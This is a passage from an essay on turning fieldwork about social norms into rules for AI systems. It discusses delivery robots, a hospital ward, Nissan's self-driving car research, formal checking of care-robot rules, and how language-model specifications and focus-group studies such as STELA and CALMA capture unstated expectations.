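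The hesitation may not have gone away either. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) reports on Brown's filming in the United States, where self-driving cars at four-way junctions took a long time to decide whether to go, and sometimes then moved at the same moment as another car. These accounts show that the problem is real, but not how common it is today, because none of them gives a rate and people who upload videos of self-driving cars probably favour dramatic moments.

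### Walking with a robot all day

Researchers can't control where a company's delivery robot goes, and a passing robot is soon out of sight. So in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2025) propose a walk-along method, following the robots on foot throughout the robots' working day. They spent a week in each of two districts of Seoul where delivery robots had been running for over a year, long enough for some of the novelty to wear off.

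The researchers first used the delivery apps to map the shops and pick-up points, and ordered food to learn how fast the robots moved and how often they paused. Each day they waited near the docking station, walked with a robot when it set out, and noted its route, its timing and the people it encountered. Once they knew how the robots usually behaved, they also watched from across the street, where they could more easily see when people noticed a robot and stepped aside.

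The researchers also interviewed people they met along the way, including street cleaners, shopkeepers and delivery riders. When a robot approached a woman handing out flyers, she gestured at it and told it to move along quickly. The lights at the crossing were slow to change, so the researchers had time to ask her how the robot affected her work. Someone analysing a video of the encounter a month later would have only her gesture and what she said to the robot.

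Following the robots all day also showed that people's reactions depended on the hour. Office workers on their way to lunch complained that the robot was in the way. On their way back, some patted it and said, "Oh, it's here again!" A researcher who came only at noon might have concluded that they disliked it. Their reactions probably depended on the robot's behavior as well as their mood, because it stopped and honked more often when the pavement was crowded.

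The robots signaled people to move by honking or playing a recorded message, "Hello, I'm delivering. Let me pass by." Cheon and Shin noticed that the robots did this only when a person was in the way, and never for a dog, a banner or another robot. People nearly always gave way, and the robots rarely moved aside first. The message was polite, but a pedestrian who said "excuse me" to everyone and never stepped aside would soon seem rude.

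The researchers themselves broke a local expectation. When the two women approached a delivery rider resting on a bench, he brusquely told them he was busy because he took them for missionaries, who in South Korea often work in pairs and approach strangers politely. After they explained, he apologised and agreed to an interview. If they had not learned why he was annoyed, they might have recorded him as someone who resented questions about robots.

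### From a reaction to a norm

The researchers could easily explain the rider's annoyance because they could talk to him. An analyst working from film usually has to choose between several explanations. Reeves and colleagues describe a pedestrian with a buggy who moved towards the shop fronts to let a delivery robot pass. The robot was steering around a bin and kept coming, so the pedestrian had to stop completely, and then blew out their cheeks as it drove by. Reeves and colleagues take this as evidence of a norm that someone pushing a buggy often has priority where space is tight. They say the expression may also have acknowledged that buggies mean nothing to a robot.

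Both could be true, but the pedestrian might also have been late, or tired enough to react the same way to a badly parked van. More film could help separate these explanations. If people without buggies react the same way, the robot is probably just annoying. Film of a human pedestrian blocking a buggy would be more useful. An apology from that pedestrian would be better evidence of a rule than irritation from the person pushing the buggy, because it would show that the person who broke the rule accepts it too. The robot in this clip just drove on, so the clip lacks that evidence.

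The norm may also be local. Reeves and colleagues limit their claim to the culture they studied. Reeves's *Understanding Robot Autonomy in Public* describes a follow-on study of a new robot service in Stockholm that will allow a comparison.

Politeness is at least as hard to interpret as annoyance. Someone who steps aside for a robot may be being courteous, or may just want to avoid being hit by a 35-kilogram machine. Pelikan and colleagues warn that people who accommodate a robot have not necessarily accepted it.

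A lack of reaction can also mislead researchers. In Seoul, passers-by fiddled with the robots' antennas and opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants. Cheon and Shin conclude that there were no social norms yet about touching them. But this follows only if the people who might have objected, such as customers waiting for food from those robots, were there to see it.

Film also leaves people out. A camera that follows a robot records only the people who come near it, and the footage can't show whether they are meeting it for the first time or the hundredth. The two researchers who filmed in England weren't disabled, and they acknowledge that this affected what they could learn about walking near the robots. Most bystanders hadn't consented to being filmed, and the precautions that protect them also remove some of the evidence. The team in England avoided filming children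 where they could, and the airport team didn't keep the camera on people who seemed uncomfortable, some of whom may have been uncomfortable about the robot.

Suppose a wheelchair user met a delivery robot on a narrow pavement, had to reverse to the last dropped kerb, and has used another street ever since. Researchers filming that pavement would see only people who could step aside, however long they filmed.

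## Turning field observations into rules a machine can follow

After two months on a hospital ward, an ethnographer has a few hundred pages of notes about phone calls, drug rounds and who may speak to whom. An engineer can't do much with these notes, so the ethnographer first works out which incidents belong together, what rule would explain them and where that rule stops applying. She then writes a norm statement, which records the norm with its setting, parties, exceptions and supporting evidence.

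### From incidents to a rule

She starts by coding her notes, which here means attaching short labels to passages. She labels every interruption, what the nurse was doing at the time, and how people reacted. She can then compare incidents that happened weeks apart.

| Interruption | What the nurse was doing | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| The ethnographer reports a phone call | Counting tablets at the trolley | Another nurse leads her away |
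| The ethnographer reports a phone call | Pushing the trolley to the next bed | The nurse takes the call |
| A doctor asks about a patient | Counting tablets at the trolley | The nurse answers, and complains about him once he has gone |
| A colleague shouts that a patient has collapsed | Counting tablets at the trolley | The nurse runs to help, and nobody objects |

The two phone calls suggest that the counting matters, not the trolley, although nurse B said "Not at the trolley." Her meaning was clear enough to someone standing next to her, but a machine that took her words literally would hold back calls whenever a nurse was wheeling the trolley.

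The doctor's question is harder to interpret, because doctors might be exempt from the rule or might break it and get away with it. The nurse's complaint suggests the second. A developer needs to know which is true, because an assistant can pass on a doctor's question in the middle of a count if doctors are exempt, but should wait if they are not.

Next, the ethnographer looks for counterexamples. If someone interrupted a count and nobody minded, she may have missed an exception. If people minded an interruption when nobody was counting, her rule may be too narrow. Suppose a nurse who is measuring a dose into a syringe also waves people away. The rule might then become something like "On this ward, don't speak to a nurse who is counting or measuring medicines, unless a patient is in danger."

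### Telling a norm from a habit

A rule can fit every incident in the field notes and still describe only a habit. In *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri calls a shared habit of this kind a custom, and gives the example of using umbrellas in the rain. Counting the people who use umbrellas doesn't show whether anyone thinks they ought to.

The words people use for a practice also don't settle what kind of practice it is. Bicchieri et al., in *A diagnostic of collective practices*, complain that a single practice, such as child marriage, can be called culture, custom, convention or moral imperative with no theory behind the choice.

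Better evidence comes from what happens when someone departs from the pattern, including reprimands, apologies and concealment. *Social Norms and Social Practices*, a philosophy paper, discusses the possibility that many people break a norm in secret. Others' disapproval then explains why they hide it. If a nurse glances down the corridor before skipping a required second signature, that is some evidence of a norm, even if most nurses skip it. She might only be afraid of her manager, though, so the ethnographer needs to see whether she also hides it from other nurses.

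The ethnographer can also ask nurse B whether she would still object to interruptions if everyone else stopped minding them. She might well say yes, because a miscount can hurt a patient. Her objection then doesn't depend on what others expect, so by Bicchieri's definition she isn't following a social norm, while a clerk who keeps quiet only because the nurses would tell her off is. *Norms in the Wild*, a review of Bicchieri's book of that name, suggests that a single rule can be both a custom and a norm in the same group.

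A norm statement should therefore include people's reasons for the norm. If the hospital bought a machine that counted tablets, nurse B's reason would no longer apply, and staff might soon drop the rule. A developer who had recorded only the rule wouldn't know to check whether staff still followed it.

### What a second coder can show

So far everything depends on one person's reading of her own notes. A common safeguard is to have a second analyst label some of the same material independently. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, a guide for health researchers, recommends deciding beforehand which data both people will label and how they will settle disagreements. It also recommends keeping a record of every change to the list of labels.

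The simplest measure of agreement is the share of passages that both analysts labelled the same way, but this can be misleading when a label is rare. Suppose two analysts go through 1,000 passages looking for reprimands. Both label the same eight passages as reprimands, and each labels ten more that the other doesn't. They have labelled 980 passages the same way, which is 98% agreement, although they agreed on only eight of the 28 passages that either labelled a reprimand.

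Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement to expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the chance agreement. Each analyst used the label for 1.8% of passages, so pₑ is 0.018² + 0.982², or about 0.965, and κ is only about 0.43. The same thing happens in practice. In *The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching*, a study of a teaching method, two researchers agreed 97.85% of the time and got a kappa of 0.41.

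Researchers often interpret such a number using a 1977 scale that calls anything from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) points out that the scale's creators called it "clearly arbitrary". McDonald and her colleagues reviewed three years of papers from two leading conferences on how people use computers and found that only about one in nine qualitative papers reported a statistic of this kind.

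High agreement shows that two people can apply a set of labels consistently, but not that the labels are right. If the ethnographer's instructions say that a nurse who doesn't look up is annoyed, two careful analysts will both record annoyance every time a nurse is concentrating. For this reason, Nevedal, Kowalski and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, object to journal reviewers demanding agreement statistics. They prefer researchers to discuss the material until they reach a shared interpretation. Discussion draws on more of what each person knows, but a confident colleague can also sway the others, and the agreed answer won't show that this happened.

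Low agreement is also ambiguous, because the second analyst may have found a mistake or may not understand notes written by someone who was there. McDonald and colleagues mention that sometimes only the person who wrote raw field notes can interpret them.

A developer has good reason to bring in the second analyst later, when the norm statement is finished. She could read it and then judge which of 50 incidents she hasn't seen before break the norm. If she and the ethnographer often disagree, the statement probably leaves out something the ethnographer knows from being on the ward, and an engineer or a model using it would lack the same information. This would test the wording of the statement, but finding out whether the nurses really hold the norm would require asking them.

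### Taking the findings back

Returning findings to the people they describe is called member checking. *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking* (Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in a study of the pressures that push local people towards illegal activity in Pù Mát National Park, Vietnam. The researchers took their preliminary findings to 88 people in 18 sessions. In the villages, men and women met in separate groups, looked at a picture of each pressure, said whether any were missing, and put them in order of importance.

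More than half of the 88 hadn't taken part in the earlier fieldwork, so they couldn't say whether the researchers had understood a particular interview. They could still judge whether the findings were true of their village. This is a more useful check for a norm, because members of the group should recognise the norm even if they never met the researcher.

Power also affected who took part. Village heads recruited the villagers, and the park chose the nine staff members who attended, all of them men. Rakowski and colleagues conclude that the exercise was valuable mainly for the conversation it started, and less for confirming the findings.

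Nevedal and colleagues are more sceptical. People may struggle to judge findings that researchers have anonymised and combined, and some will want to rewrite what they said. Busy frontline staff often don't have time to check anything. Nevedal's team recommends asking clarifying questions during the fieldwork instead, as Beyer and Holtzblatt did with the secretary.

Some findings from the ward would be embarrassing. If the nurses deny that they let doctors interrupt a count, the ethnographer may be wrong, or the nurses may not want to see the practice in writing. She will probably learn more by describing a particular case and asking what the doctor should have done. If the nurses still disagree with her, the norm statement should include both their objection and her evidence.

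### Piggybacking at four-way stops

A small group of social scientists at Nissan went through this process for self-driving cars and then had to hand the results to engineers. Nissan opened a research centre in Silicon Valley in 2013, and its director, Maarten Sierhuis, wanted cars that would fit into city traffic without being too aggressive or endlessly giving way. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin, 2016) describes how his social scientists tried to work out what that meant.

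Researchers recorded intersections with fixed cameras and stopped road users to ask about what had just happened. They also accompanied people driving or walking through a city, then watched the recordings with them. To compare American streets with those elsewhere, they used a short study in São Paulo and video from cyclists there and in Amsterdam.

The engineers wanted the results as state-transition diagrams. These diagrams list the states someone can be in, such as "waiting" and "crossing the street", and what moves them from one to another. With a good enough diagram, a car could predict what a pedestrian was about to do and respond.

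One finding suited this format very well. At an American four-way stop, drivers cross in the order they arrived, and the car on the right goes first if there is a conflict. The researchers noticed that drivers regularly go ahead of their turn in a way that other people accept. Suppose a red car is crossing and is in the way of a blue car, which is next. A yellow car arrived after the blue one, but its path is clear, so it crosses at the same time as the red car. The researchers called this piggybacking. As a norm statement, it might look like this:

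| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | Four-way stops in American cities, in or before 2016 |
| Parties | The road user whose turn it is (red), the driver who is next but blocked (blue), and a driver further back (yellow) |
| Usual rule | Cross in order of arrival, and give way to the right if there is a conflict |
| Norm | Yellow may cross with red if red is blocking blue and yellow's own path is clear |
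| Variations | Pedestrians piggyback on other pedestrians, and cars on slower bicycles |
| Exceptions | Probably not if blue would have to wait longer as a result, or if someone is about to step into the road |
| Evidence | Video showing the practice "with some frequency" |
| Still to check | How blue reacts, how people react when yellow goes without red's cover, and whether the norm holds elsewhere |

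The exceptions are guesses, because Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin don't list any. They also don't describe how blocked drivers react, which would be the best evidence that piggybacking is acceptable and not just common. The norm is a permission, so yellow does nothing wrong by waiting. (Whether a car should copy people who break the traffic rules is a separate question.)

The engineers were eager to program piggybacking. The car's software already tracked the order in which vehicles arrived and detected whether the car's path was clear, so the engineers could express the norm using that information.

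They had much more trouble with pedestrians. In one recording, two women walk up to an intersection and step into the road. One slows down, looks left and points, the other looks where she is pointing, and they stop. The waiting driver sees that they are working out where to go, and drives on. A self-driving car would have to treat the women as a pair to reach the same conclusion. Software that tracked them as two separate pedestrians would have no basis for connecting one woman's pointing with the other's stopping.

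In another recording, a woman takes a big step into the road from behind a parked car. Nissan's researchers could see that she was the driver, walking round to her door, and that a woman on the pavement was probably her passenger. Software that treated her as a moving object would detect a possible collision.

The researchers did not break each scene down into posture, gaze and position, because they thought this would lose what mattered and might not help the next time people did the same thing slightly differently. They easily interested the engineers in these examples but struggled to say what the engineers should do about them.

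Their other success was a strip of lights, which they proposed putting along the front and sides of a driverless car to signal to people nearby. At stop signs they had seen people negotiate over who should go first, and a car with nobody at the wheel can't wave. In one case, a woman held her partner back and waved a driver on, the driver waved the couple on instead, and they crossed. The group tried the lights on a remote-controlled toy car, first asking colleagues to cross in front of it, linger or jaywalk, and later watching what people did when they came across it in the building.

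They had hoped the lights would let the car negotiate, but it would have had to follow people's responses continuously and adapt to them, which was far beyond the system at the time. The lights, which Nissan called the Intention Indicator, therefore only display what the car is going to do. At the stop sign, the driver waved back at the woman, and then the couple crossed. A car with this device could show them its plan but couldn't adjust to their response.

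The indicator was popular inside Nissan, which put it on a concept car at the Tokyo Motor Show in October 2015. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin acknowledged that American rules didn't allow coloured signal lights on the front of a car, and that the lights might add little because drivers mostly show their intentions by how they move.

### The problem of exceptions

Even simple traffic rules depend on judgement about when to apply them. Driving at the speed limit is too fast on a street where children are playing, and in other places most drivers exceed it. Cars must never cross a double yellow line, but drivers do it to get round a turning vehicle, and a car that waited instead would hold up everyone behind it. At a four-way stop the first car to arrive goes first, but cars stop at different distances from their lines and some never fully stop, so it can be unclear which arrived first.

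Adding more rules creates more terms to define. Suppose the engineers tell the car to slow down when children are playing by the road, and they define playing as children moving irregularly within three metres of the kerb. This definition wrongly includes a school class straggling towards a museum and misses a girl crouching behind a parked van in a game of hide-and-seek. If the engineers added a rule about hiding, they would have to define hiding too.

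Adding exceptions still helps, because straggling school classes are more common than hide-and-seek beside a busy road, and a rule that handles the common cases prevents a lot of mistakes. But every exception uses words that need interpreting, so at some point the car or its designer has to recognise a case that nobody wrote down. People do this partly by knowing what the rule is for. A driver slows down for playing children because a child might run out, and that reason also applies to the girl behind the van.

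### Checking rules for a care robot

Some computer scientists accept that rules will have exceptions and try to check that the exceptions work together. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, propose a process with five stages. A team lists what the system can sense and do, writes rules with the people it will affect, checks the rules for problems, builds them into the system, and verifies that the system obeys them. Their main example is a robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Three of its rules are:

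| When | The robot must | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is occupied, in which case it reminds them later |
| The smoke alarm sounds | Call for emergency help within 2 minutes | (No exception) |
| Someone is on the floor | Call for emergency help within 4 minutes | The person doesn't agree, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes |

Software found two faults in these sensible-looking rules. One is a conflict between the second and third rules. If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot must call for help by the third minute because of the smoke but mustn't call before the fourth because of the refusal. The other fault is worse, because someone who is unconscious can't agree to anything, so the robot would treat their silence as a refusal and not call for help. A program that checks the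 whole set of rules caught this second fault by testing whether the robot could still do what it was built to do.

Calinescu and colleagues fix the second fault by making the exception apply only if the user is responsive. The robot then needs a way to check, such as asking "Are you okay?" They resolve the conflict by shortening the ban on calling from four minutes to one, which always leaves at least a minute to report a fire. But the rule then protects a refusal for only one minute, even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke would have avoided this, and the smoke alarm does take priority in their description of the robot's runtime controls.

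The software can show that two rules conflict, but it can't determine how long a robot should respect "I'm fine" from someone on the floor. A fieldworker could help by watching what good carers do. They may wait, bring a chair and ask again in a different way, since people who fall are often embarrassed.

The final stage checks a design against the rules. In one example, the engineers let the robot finish its current job before responding to an emergency. The checking program produced a sequence of events in which the robot was busy fetching ingredients and took five minutes to call for help. Calinescu and colleagues treat cancelling a project as a good result if nobody can write acceptable rules for it or build a system that follows them.

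The format can handle piggybacking too. When an exception applies and comes with no response of its own, the main rule simply stops applying, which is how a permission works. A rule for Nissan's car could say

when StoppedAtJunction then WaitForTurn unless (earlierCarsBlocked and ownPathClear)

and the car would then be free to go but not required to.

The car could detect both conditions in brackets. In the mealtime rule, by contrast, "userOccupied" stands for any personal activity that the robot shouldn't interrupt. Families and nurses have complicated expectations about what counts, which the rule reduces to a yes or no. The checks assume that this answer is correct. A team could prove that the robot never interrupts an occupied user even if the robot's definition of "occupied" leaves out prayer or a difficult phone call.

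Calinescu and colleagues mostly start from laws, standards and broad principles such as autonomy, but they also list customs and social conventions as sources. They chose the robot's tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Norm statements from fieldwork could be used in the second stage, where they would be most useful for defining conditions like "userOccupied".

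### Can a model just read the norm statement?

Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin wrote that engineers had to specify in advance how a car should act in every situation. They thought machine learning might make this a little easier but said it didn't amount to judgement. Their account of what software can do is now badly out of date. A current model that takes images could probably recognize from a few frames that the two women are together and that the other woman is getting into her car. It can also apply a norm written in ordinary English, with examples, to cases the text doesn't cover. Researchers already give language models principles in this form, including some drawn from focus groups.

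A pedestrian cares less about whether this counts as judgement than about whether the car stops. If a model can use a written statement that children may run into the road to recognise the girl behind the van, it handles a case that the list of definitions couldn't. This is a strong reply to the problem of exceptions, and it leaves much less need to turn fieldwork into diagrams.

A model that interprets norm statements better will follow a wrong one more faithfully, for example when the ethnographer has mistaken one nurse's preference for a rule of the ward. A model also has to fill in whatever the statement leaves out, probably with what is usual elsewhere. Those guesses are likely to be wrong where local expectations are unusual, which is where fieldwork is most useful. The examples given with the statement influence how the model fills these gaps, but ten examples of clerks interrupting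 nurses give it little guidance on what to do when a patient's daughter is standing at the trolley in tears.

Prose is also harder to check than rules. The care robot's three rules were precise enough for a program to find the case of the unconscious user. With a paragraph about respecting people's wishes after a fall, a developer can test the model on many imagined falls but can't show that no bad case remains. Developers can use both prose and rules. Calinescu and colleagues suggest using the rules to organise training data and running them as a separate check on what the robot does. A model could then decide whether someone is occupied, while a short list of fixed rules makes sure the robot calls for help when there is smoke.

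A large model may also be too slow for a car, which has a fraction of a second to react. Developers can avoid this delay by training a small network to copy the large model, as in Yang and colleagues' crossing game, but they then have to check the copy as well.

### Dourish's objection

The computer scientist Paul Dourish questions whether people should look to ethnography for rules at all. In the 2000s, fieldwork papers at computing conferences usually ended with a section called "Implications for Design", and reviewers tended to mark them down if they didn't. Dourish (2006) argues in *Implications for Design* that this is a bad way to judge ethnography, for four reasons.

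- It treats ethnographers as collectors of facts and ignores their interpretation. He quotes Diana Forsythe's remark that an ethnographer is not a tape recorder.
- It puts social scientists at the service of engineers, who decide which findings count.
- It assumes that designers finish a technology and people then use it as intended, when people are always adapting technology to their own purposes.
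- It turns the people studied into material for a report, much as colonial administrators once wanted usable accounts of the people they governed.

Dourish thinks contextual inquiry is a different activity from ethnography, rather than a simplified form of it, because contextual inquiry puts the implications for design first.

In *Responsibilities and Implications*, Dourish (2007) replies to the many readers who took him to mean that ethnography is useless for design. He argues that it is more useful than they realise, and gives an example from Ifaluk, a Micronesian atoll. The anthropologist Catherine Lutz found that people there have a word, *song*, for justified anger. Adults warn children not to provoke it by being loud or playing too close to their elders, and people value this anger because it restrains antisocial behaviour.

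An engineer could take a rule from this about noise near old people. More importantly, a system that detects when people are upset and tries to calm them down could interfere with one of the ways people on Ifaluk hold each other to their norms. Computer scientists were working on such systems at the time, but Lutz had no interest in technology, so her work doesn't list implications for design. Dourish (2009) makes the strong general claim that ethnography transforms design by changing how designers think about use, not by giving them better data.

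One reply is that designers and ethnographers have different goals. *Ethnography in HCI* (2006), a blog post by a co-author of *The Design Way*, says that designers immerse themselves in a situation to come up with an idea, within a limited time, for something that doesn't exist yet, while ethnographers do it to understand what is already there. A designer who takes a crude rule from a subtle study therefore hasn't necessarily misunderstood it.

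Other ethnographers objected from the opposite direction. In *Ethnography Considered Harmful* (2009), Crabtree, Rodden and colleagues examined newer kinds of ethnography that offered designers cultural interpretations and critiques of design itself, and asked what these meant in practice.

The dispute has since reached robotics. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Whose Perspective are We Studying in Ethnographic HRI?*, describe how following delivery robots around English towns changed their point of view. They learned which kerbs gave the robots trouble, began to move like them, and found themselves working out how the robots were programmed when they were supposed to be studying pedestrians. To correct for this, they analysed the film from the pedestrians' side first and left advice for designers until the end of the paper.

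A developer who needs an assistant to behave well on a ward next month needs something like a rule. Dourish doesn't object to that, and he praises a study of air traffic control that was closely tied to design. His worry about who decides which findings count is harder to answer, and the Nissan case supports it. The engineers took up piggybacking because their software already had a queue in it. According to Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin, the engineers tended to set aside observations that didn't fit their diagrams as compelling but rather irrelevant. Yet a car that misreads someone stepping into the road could hit her, which is far worse than the few seconds a driver loses waiting behind the blue car.

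## Qualitative evidence in writing, training and testing language models

The engineers at Nissan needed a diagram before they could use a finding from fieldwork. Companies that build language models, by contrast, write their specifications in ordinary English, so they could include the example of the nurse at the trolley as easily as any other. They already tell their models to look for unstated expectations, though apparently without first observing people in wards or kitchens.

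### Unstated expectations in model specifications

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five things Claude should consider when given a task. One is "background desiderata", meaning "implicit standards and preferences a response should conform to, even if not explicitly stated". It adds that users might not mention these standards even when asked to spell out their goals, which makes the standards very close to tacit norms. In its example, someone who wants help with a program probably doesn't want Claude to switch to a different programming language.

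They also warn Claude against guessing too much. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, but someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its substance changed. If a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the company's models to consider the "plausible implicit goals and preferences" of users, developers and third parties. In one example, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI counts a flat "no" as a mistake, because a parent may be listening with a child. It prefers the reply that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't, and that what matters is the special feeling of finding a surprise in the morning.

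This is nearly the same problem as the message in the kitchen. Someone other than the user may be listening, and the model has to infer that from the subject because it can't see the room. A question about the tooth fairy suggests a child is nearby. A brother's question about how much longer a friend is staying suggests the friend may be in the house. Even without any fieldwork, a current model that followed OpenAI's instruction might well wait until the woman was alone.

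The same approach works less well where local expectations are unusual. OpenAI tells its models to avoid pointless questions by assuming that users have goals and preferences "similar to an average, reasonable human being". Such a person, if new to the ward, would probably tell a nurse at the trolley that she had a phone call, as the ethnographer did on her fourth day.

A hospital could fill this gap with its own instructions. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow a business's unexplained instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it, as a new employee would. Their example is an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take its answer as official advice about delays. A hospital could write "Don't pass calls to a nurse who is counting medicines." For agents on longer tasks, OpenAI wants the user and the model to agree beforehand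 on what the agent may do and when it must stop and ask. It suggests recording this agreement in a form with a free-text field, which could hold a norm statement.

Anthropic could also add norms itself. *Claude's new constitution*, which announced the document, explains that the company also gives Claude more specific guidelines, often containing knowledge that Claude lacks by default. But whoever writes the instruction has to know the norm. For example, a hospital manager who wrote down the nurses' own answer, "when we're busy", would get an assistant that never passed on a call.

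Both companies have consulted outsiders, but neither appears to have used fieldwork to write these passages. Anthropic thanks external reviewers and lists several Claude models among the constitution's authors. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with its specification. OpenAI made some changes where they disagreed, and according to its *Model Release Notes*, public input of this kind contributed to the September 2025 version. The company has since revised the specification several times, most recently in August 2026, when it added guidance on teenage users, false premises and the limits of what its models can do.

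OpenAI has also collected something closer to qualitative evidence by letting participants write their own criteria for a good answer. Participants rated how much each of their criteria mattered from 0 to 10, with a minus sign for things the model should avoid. OpenAI didn't show these criteria to the other participants, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. This method can uncover an expectation that no researcher had thought of, but it can't show whether anyone else shares it, and so whether it is a norm.

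### STELA's focus groups

Google DeepMind's STELA study let participants hear each other's expectations. Between December 2022 and March 2023, Bergman and colleagues held eight online focus groups, two for each of four historically marginalised American communities. The 44 participants were 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians.

The researchers first asked experts on abuse directed at each community to list typical themes, such as treating Latino people as illegal immigrants. They then had a language model play both a user and a chatbot in dialogues where the chatbot touched on those themes. They picked six to ten dialogues for each session from hundreds, leaving out any that were obviously harmless or significantly toxic, because ambiguous dialogues would give people more to discuss.

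Before the session, participants rated how appropriate each dialogue was on a seven-point scale and explained why. They then discussed the dialogues for 90 minutes with a professional moderator, and rated each one again without seeing the others' ratings. The published article doesn't compare the two sets of ratings, so readers can't tell whether the discussion changed people's minds or only drew out their reasons.

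In one dialogue, someone from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a computer science PhD. The chatbot first says they would probably be eligible. When the person mentions five years of work as a software engineer, it tells them they no longer count as underprivileged. One comment from the groups was that you don't want to discourage someone "right off the bat". Another was that the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't judge and sent the person to somebody who could.

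People noticed the norm "don't turn applicants away on partial information" when they read a dialogue that broke it, though few would have listed it if asked what they expect of a chatbot. The sample dialogues were therefore a mild, safe version of a breakdown, and a researcher can produce hundreds of them in an afternoon.

Two of the researchers turned the comments into rules. For instance, when a participant said an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. After they merged rules that had come up in several sessions and experts checked the wording against what participants had said, 38 rules remained.

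The two researchers kept a rule even if only one of them had spotted it. That makes the list more complete, but one person's remark could become a rule for everyone. Bergman and colleagues define norms much as Bicchieri does, yet they asked participants what they personally found appropriate, not what they thought other people would. The second round of ratings could help by showing whether the rest of the group agreed with the person who complained.

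### How the rules compared with developers' own

Bergman and colleagues then sorted their rules into ten categories and did the same with three sets of rules that developers had written for models of the time: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table gives each category's share of the labels in each set.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
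| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble (admits uncertainty, doesn't presume) | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Honest about being an AI and what it can do | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Respects human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Defers to humanity's interests | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

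Ten of STELA's 38 rules (26%) concerned impartiality and five (13%) concerned harmlessness. Twenty-five of Claude's 57 rules (44%) and all 11 of Llama 2's concerned harmlessness. Some rules had more than one label, so these figures are not exact shares of rules.

The participants seem to have wanted a fair and careful adviser, while the developers were more worried about their chatbots causing harm. Participants also did not mention existential risk or AI's possible long-term capabilities, and they asked for no rules about human rights such as privacy.

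The choice of dialogues probably explains much of this. The experts had supplied themes about prejudice, and people who read dialogues in which a chatbot is subtly unfair will talk about fairness. The researchers had also removed the most toxic dialogues, so participants had less reason to ask for rules against toxic answers. Developers had to think about people who want help building a weapon, and the groups would probably have wanted a rule about that too if a dialogue had raised it. Each community's first session did include a question about what was missing, but the question was about gaps in the themes participants had just discussed.

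The comparison is also dated, because by February 2025 at least one developer had covered some of what the STELA participants found lacking. OpenAI's specification from that month included "Uphold fairness" and presenting views from across a range of opinion, and both were among the principles covered by the prompts OpenAI used to collect people's criteria.

The detail may be the more lasting contribution. Latino participants didn't want a chatbot to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens", and African American participants said it should not infer race from skin colour. Participants also gave reasons, which can make general rules easier to apply. For example, a rule against giving unqualified advice is easier to apply once someone has explained that bad advice about costs could put a student off higher education. The apparent differences between communities are less reliable because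 they are based on few rules. Bergman and colleagues describe the women's groups as emphasising consideration, but those groups have four labels in that category, compared with three each for the African American and Southeast Asian groups.

Discussing a dialogue is still very different from watching someone use a chatbot. The participants read finished, machine-written conversations and never talked to the chatbot themselves. A real applicant, who might be typing an hour before the deadline with a parent reading over their shoulder, would notice different faults. Like the raters who produce preference data, a focus group sees only the text, not the setting in which people use the chatbot.

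### Votes, interviews and self-coded conversations

Other projects have reached more people by asking less of each. For Collective Constitutional AI (Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), about 1,000 Americans used the online platform Polis to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. In Moral Graph Elicitation (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about what they would want an AI to pay attention to in a particular dilemma. Participants then judged which of the resulting values were wiser. Both methods are better suited to values than to tacit norms because they require people to put their expectations into words.

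Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *CALMA*, criticise STELA for relying on dialogues that researchers had chosen, and instead let participants talk to the chatbot themselves. Participants first learned to label conversations by studying examples from an unrelated subject, so that the examples wouldn't suggest answers. They then chatted with a history-tutor chatbot about whatever they liked, labelled what they noticed in its replies, and met to agree on which qualities mattered most.

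The pilot involved 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 15 professionals from India. The students all labelled the same answer about Thanksgiving, and their labels ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". Both groups often used the word "bias", but the students mostly meant race and cultural framing, while the Indian group meant religion and colonial rule. A researcher who only counted labels would have concluded that the two groups agreed.

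The discussions also produced distinctions that a questionnaire would probably have missed. One participant had learned at school that Gutenberg invented the printing press, and later discovered that Korea and China had earlier printing technology. An American student who asks about the first president obviously means George Washington, but a question about who invented printing calls much less clearly for a Western answer. The students made geographical breadth one of their six final qualities. The Indian group's eleven qualities included whether the tutor lets teachers switch between schools of thought.

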